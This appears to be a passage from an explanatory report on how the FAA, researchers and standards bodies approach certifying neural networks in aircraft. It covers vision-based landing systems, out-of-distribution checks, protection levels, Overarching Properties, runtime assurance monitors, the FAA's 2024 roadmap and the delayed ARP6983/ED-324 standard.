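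This is reasonable evidence that the network mostly uses the runway. But it had trained on other approaches to all three runways, so the tests do not show what it relies on at an unfamiliar runway, where relying on memorized surroundings would do the most harm. Balduzzi and colleagues caution that such methods cannot establish how well a network generalizes.

### Rejecting unsuitable images

Any statistical guarantee applies only to images from the operating space, so the VLS design includes out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Part of it is conventional software that checks the aircraft's rough position and the image's brightness, contrast and sharpness. The other part rejects an image if the extractor's uncertainty estimate is too high compared with its estimates for the training images.

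Balduzzi and colleagues tested the uncertainty check on validation images and on a collection of the detector's false detections from flights. They report a recall of 0.964 and a precision of 0.986. Recall makes sense here only as the share of good images that pass, because it rises in their results as the check becomes more lenient, although their text implies that it is the share of unsuitable images that the check catches. On that reading, the check rejects 3.6% of good images, mostly of runways that are very far away, very close or hard to see, and 1.4% of the images it accepts are false detections. The 1.4% depends on how many false detections were in the test, so it does not show what share of them the check catches.

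Either way, the results are good for the kind of input tested. Balduzzi and colleagues also list images from unsupported environments and images with camera defects as cases to test, but give no results for them. The check works only if the network's uncertainty estimate is high when its output is wrong. On unseen runways, the errors were often much larger than the network estimated.

### Later research on vision-based landing

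Balduzzi and colleagues left the question of robustness, whether a small change to an image can cause a large change in the output, to a full certification process. Formal verification can sometimes answer this question by proving that no change within a given range alters the result. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) applies it to changes in how a flat surface appears in an image when the camera moves. For runways, the researchers had to shrink the images to 32 by 32 pixels to make verification feasible with current methods, and their network only decided whether a runway was present. Daedalean's extractor takes in 16 times as many pixels and has a much harder task.

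*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes how to add uncertainty estimates to an existing network that locates points on a runway, so that a Kalman filter can use its output. Romeo Valentin, one of the FAA report's authors, has continued this line of work at Stanford University with funding from an Airbus subsidiary. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), Valentin, Katz and colleagues trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway and estimate the uncertainty of each position. Their most accurate version had an average error of half a pixel. The version they examined most closely was slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing its uncertainty estimates by about 20% for safety-critical use.

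Daedalean had decided against using corners, but they make it possible to check whether the measurements are consistent. Daedalean's six image measurements determine the six numbers of the pose exactly, so they are always consistent with one another. Four corners give eight measurements, two more than necessary. The software finds the pose that fits them best, calculates where the corners should appear from that pose, and compares those positions with the network's. If the differences are too large for the estimated uncertainties, it rejects the image. GPS receivers use the same principle to detect a faulty satellite signal.

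Valentin and colleagues tested the check by simulating a network that places the far end of the runway 184 meters too close. The faulty cases stood out from the normal ones. The check gets weaker when the errors at different corners are correlated, and it fails if all four corners shift together in a way that matches another possible pose. The researchers divided their images at random between training and validation, so images of the same runway were probably in both sets, as with Daedalean's random frames. This limits the evidence on new runways. They used a public dataset, LARD, so others can repeat the work. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), studies of vision-based landing typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator, and rarely describe in detail how they built their datasets.

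Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, deal directly with rare large errors. A protection level is a limit that the pose error will exceed only with a specified small probability, even if the check has missed a fault. For each component of the pose, they calculate it as

$$PL = g\,\lambda + k\,s$$

Here $\lambda$ is the largest disagreement between the corners that could plausibly go undetected, and $g$ is the greatest pose error that a fault can cause per unit of disagreement. The second term covers ordinary noise, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the pose estimate and $k$ is a safety factor. If the protection level exceeds what is safe for the landing, the system reports that it is unavailable and the aircraft has to rely on other instruments.

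The method covers a fault in only one corner at a time because it uses four corners and the pose is unknown. It therefore doesn't cover the case where the network mistakes another line for the end of the runway, which makes two corners wrong. More reference points would help, and the paper's formula implies that getting the aircraft's orientation from another instrument would too.

The calculation also requires the probability that the network misplaces a corner badly. For GPS satellites, the equivalent figure comes from years of monitoring. Bruvik and colleagues write that nothing comparable exists for neural networks, so they assume a fault rate and treat faults at different corners as independent. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent images without a fault, by the same rule as for whole approaches. If errors last three seconds, as they did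 in Daedalean's system, collecting those images would take 250 hours of approaches.

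## Other FAA studies and the research the 2024 roadmap calls for

Balduzzi and colleagues tried to measure how often a network is wrong and by how much. Much of the FAA's other research covers what a company should have to show and how an aircraft could tolerate a network's errors.

### Reviews of existing practice

In 2016, the Technical Center published *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, by Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues. Adaptive systems change their behavior in service, so they belong to what the FAA now calls learning AI. The agency's later *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* cites the study for three problems with current practice: testers need repeatable, deterministic results, developers have to trace every requirement, and tests must cover the typical range of inputs, which may be very large or keep changing. Only the second and third problems arise with a frozen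 network.

Congress ordered the research plan in section 741 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 and told the FAA to consult NASA. The plan is undated, but it refers to documents from 2021. It deals with air traffic management software more than with aircraft. The FAA intended to draft a certification framework, test it on applications it was already developing with NASA, and then plan the framework's introduction. The plan contains no deadlines or experimental results.

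The plan sensibly assumes that the model must stop learning before anyone uses it, and calls for research on how to keep the data for training, testing and demonstrating compliance separate. But it also covers commercial software that the FAA would buy nearly finished. Learning assurance would be difficult for such software because the FAA may not know how the vendor collected the data or how often the vendor used the test set. The FAA does not mention the proposed framework in its 2024 roadmap.

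A later FAA project also concerns ground systems. *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, 2025) covers software that alerts air traffic controllers and maintenance staff, helps them diagnose faults or recommends plans to them.

### Overarching Properties

A company that follows DO-178C carries out prescribed activities. The FAA and NASA have been exploring an alternative in which the company argues directly that the finished product has three properties, and chooses its own evidence. NASA's Michael Holloway defined these Overarching Properties roughly as follows:

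- Intent: the specified behavior is a correct and complete account of the behavior people want.
- Correctness: the product does what the specification says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the product that the specification does not call for has no unacceptable impact.

A conventional stall warning would lack intent if its requirements gave the wrong angle-of-attack limit. It would lack correctness if the program ignored the right-hand sensor, and innocuity if leftover code muted the warning at low speed. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI, because nobody can identify the parts of a network that the requirements do not call for.

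General Electric's researchers have tried the approach for the FAA in three phases. They began with an example at level D, then worked on a hypothetical system at level A, which Paul and colleagues described in July 2026. The system would keep an aircraft's nose aligned with the center of the runway after touchdown, for example if the pilots were incapacitated. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate unit with an input filter and a neural network. Each network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

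The researchers used an existing network that other people had trained on public images from a flight simulator. Its input is a picture of only 8 by 16 pixels, and its layers imply about 2,300 weights, roughly a thousandth as many as in one of Daedalean's extractor networks. The developers trained it on 179,327 images and tested it on 26,396. These are the average squared errors for three versions of the network:

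| Training images | Tested on morning images | Tested on night images |
|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 21.6 |
| Morning, afternoon, overcast and night | 3.2 | 15.7 |

The figures show how badly a network can fail in conditions missing from its training data. They combine errors in position and heading, so they do not show how far from the centerline the aircraft would end up. Paul and colleagues chose the third version, which does better at night than the network trained only on night images. All the images show the same runway from a camera on the right wing, so the tests don't cover other runways or the other two cameras.

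### The three arguments applied to the network

For each property, Paul and colleagues wrote a claim and a set of premises that would justify it.

The intent argument covers the requirements and the training data, because the data take over much of the role of low-level requirements. The data must suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no incorrect or malicious samples. One example requirement is that the network compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centerline whenever it receives a filtered image. This requirement sets no maximum error, so an engineer would have to add one before a test could show whether the network meets the requirement.

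To check correctness, the company tests the network once after training and again on the aircraft's hardware or a suitable substitute. It uses qualification data that played no part in development, the kind of independent test set that Daedalean lacked.

For innocuity, the researchers instead list every way the network's behavior could contribute to a hazard, including a wrong answer to a normal image. Each item then needs a requirement that addresses it, either on the network or on the system that receives its output. If the list is complete and the requirements are adequate, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact.

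The argument's main weakness is that the list may be incomplete. Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is hard to prove mathematically that a list includes every failure condition in a real-world environment. The argument is still useful because it forces the designer to consider what happens after a wrong answer, but it does not establish innocuity as firmly as its logical form suggests.

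The two sample mitigations also leave gaps. The first requires the training data to include all known non-adversarial variations that can affect the output. A network could train on all of them and still handle some badly. Paul and colleagues excluded the quality of this requirement from their study.

The second requires the flight management system to announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten cycles in a row. Like the comparison of Daedalean's four networks, this check misses shared mistakes. Two units giving the same wrong answer would prevent the announcement, and they could easily do so if they run copies of one network. An announcement also only replaces wrong steering with a loss of steering, which the researchers' hazard analysis also rates as catastrophic. A pilot could take over, but the version without human override would need another way to steer. Paul and colleagues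 describe the three units as a simple, notional example.

They conclude that the approach is promising, but that they must answer several questions before they can rigorously validate the arguments, including how to recognize unsuitable images, how to test whether a dataset is representative, and how to quantify a network's probability of failure. Bruvik and colleagues encountered the last problem when they took a statistical approach. The three properties give a company a clear way to organize its evidence, but do not make that evidence easier to get.

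### Runtime assurance

Another option is runtime assurance, which limits the consequences when the network is wrong. A monitor checks the network's output and switches to a trusted backup when the output crosses a limit. The monitor and the backup can be conventional software, which companies already know how to assure.

In its roadmap, the FAA says that research into such a system must answer three questions:

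1. Did the designers build the model that evaluates the output correctly?
2. Why is the backup not the primary system, if it can guarantee safe performance?
3. How confident can anyone be in that guarantee?

A backup would usually not be used all the time because it is safe but less useful. For example, if a monitor rejects the landing guidance early enough, the aircraft can climb away and try again. That is a good backup, but it can't replace the guidance because the aircraft still has to land. After touchdown, the aircraft may no longer be able to climb away, so a backup for the runway alignment system would have to steer it to a stop. If the backup could do that reliably in all conditions, there would be little reason to have the neural network.

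The first question may be harder. Engineers originally used such monitors to keep a system stable by holding an output below a preset threshold, but a threshold may not catch a wrong position estimate that looks plausible. Paul and colleagues write that, without information beyond the training data, it is usually impossible to tell at runtime whether a network's output for a new input is correct. A useful monitor therefore needs something else to compare the output with, such as another sensor or the geometric consistency check that Valentin and colleagues tested.

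The roadmap's only dated project on runtime assurance is to evaluate whether a "digital twin" can monitor AI in operation. A digital twin is a virtual model that receives the same inputs as the real component. Maintenance engineers already use digital twins to notice when a part starts to behave differently. An exact copy of a neural network would repeat the network's mistakes, so it could reveal faulty hardware but not bad training. An independent model could catch more, but if it were accurate enough to judge every output, the FAA's second question would apply to it too.

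*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the Department of Transportation's research library, also examines runtime assurance, along with plans for handling failures. Its main conclusion is that using AI safely in critical systems will require significant advances in assurance and certification. It also recommends more research on real-time monitoring.

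### The roadmap's research list

The FAA divides its planned research into the safety of AI and the use of AI for safety. The second group includes software that searches flight data for warning signs or helps engineers write safety reports, so only part of the planned research concerns approving neural networks.

| Project | Aim | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Compare methods and identify when each is appropriate | End of 2024 |
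| Data analytics | Assess existing methods for use in safety work | End of 2024 |
| Aberrant behavior | Collect the types of unexpected behavior that learned AI can show | End of 2025 |
| Systems and testing | Assess black-box testing and how to define system requirements | End of 2025 |
| Risk modeling | Assess how well machine learning models risk | End of 2025 |
| Runtime assurance | Evaluate digital twins as monitors | End of 2025 |
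| Numerical methods | Assess ways to analyze AI during training and qualification | Mid-2026 |
| Software verification | Evaluate proposed standards for verifying AI algorithms | No date |
| System safety reviews | Find where AI could help with analysis and reports | No date |

The work on aberrant behavior could help most with innocuity, because a designer could check the list of failure conditions against a catalog of the types of failure seen elsewhere. The catalog would grow with experience, but it could never prove that the list is complete.

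Black-box testing evaluates a system using only its inputs and outputs. How thorough it can be depends on the application. The roadmap distinguishes networks that replace a slow mathematical calculation from networks that interpret images or surroundings. When a network replaces a calculation, engineers can run the original to get the right answer for as many test inputs as they like. For camera images, people have to collect and annotate the data, and nobody can list all the scenes a camera might record.

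The FAA also wants a deeper understanding of generalization and explainability, but it has no scheduled project on either. It does not list data quality or robustness as separate research areas, although the work on numerical methods and testing could include them. These look like important omissions, given the Daedalean study's poor results on unfamiliar runways and its incomplete data. The FAA may be relying on others to study them, since it wants aviation research to focus on topics that can produce results in time to inform its decisions.

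As of December 2026, the FAA does not appear to have published a report identified as the result of any of the dated projects. The research may still be on schedule, since reports can come out long after the work ends. The 2026 report on safety-critical airborne systems was published 21 months after the work it covers ended in September 2024. Paul and colleagues' study fits another item in the roadmap, a promise of case studies on Overarching Properties, for which the FAA gave no date.

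### Policy and standards in 2026

The roadmap also includes a schedule for policy documents. The FAA planned to draft two by the end of 2024: a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and a memo listing points for them to discuss with the agency. Position papers on specific uses of machine learning were to follow in early 2026, and advisory circulars at some later date.

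There is no known published version of the statement, the memo or the position papers, and no known second version of the roadmap. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on September 28, 2026. The agency may still have met its dates, since it could have circulated drafts internally or closed an earlier consultation. In September 2025 it published a *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation*, which sets out principles and terminology for automation in general.

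Progress on individual projects has been more visible. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a September 2025 conference paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a Collins Aerospace neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm and is classified as level D. Collins gave the FAA details of its design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The two then agreed on a means of compliance in an issue paper, a document that records how a project will deal with a new certification question.

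Cofer works for Collins, and the paper presents the project as proof that companies can certify machine learning under existing processes. The agreement is progress, but it concerns the easiest kind of case, optional advice at level D. It offers little guidance for a system that interprets camera images at level C, let alone level A.

The industry is waiting for a standard that provides a general method, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019. The standard uses a W-shaped process like EASA's. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the two bodies' presentation to an FAA meeting, the first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which the training examples come with correct answers. It will exclude models that keep learning in service and anything above level C. A first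 ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026.

It missed that date. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. A companion document on example applications had a target of June 2027.

Even a finished standard may not settle the matter in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how companies develop a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. The agency has told companies that it expects requirements, and evidence that the deployed system meets them, for six characteristics:

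- precision, or how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data
- behavior, both inside and outside the operating space
- expected error in use
- the level of confidence in the output, as a statistical measure
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data over the valid range of inputs

The last two bring back robustness and part of data quality, which the roadmap does not list as research areas. The list also fits the idea behind Overarching Properties, that the properties of the finished product should count for more than the process. But the list does not specify how much precision or completeness is enough at each level, which the FAA still has to decide.

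The industry's certification specialists have somewhat different priorities. Bezzecchi and colleagues, whose companies sell in both Europe and the United States, want one certification process that both regulators accept. They warn that certifying twice could make machine learning too expensive to use, and they recommend joint pilot projects, more detailed interim guidance and open sharing of research findings. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, the panelist Wes Ryan expects machine learning to enter service first in business aviation, where operators can afford certification and have a reason to pay for it. The FAA favors gaining early experience with experimental aircraft and small drones.

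None of this research gives companies an accepted way to certify the most critical systems. The FAA wrote in 2024 that regulators might agree on methods for high-criticality learned AI within three to five years, given focused research. In 2025 Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the standards committee had not agreed even on initial guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA would not accept applications at those levels at first.
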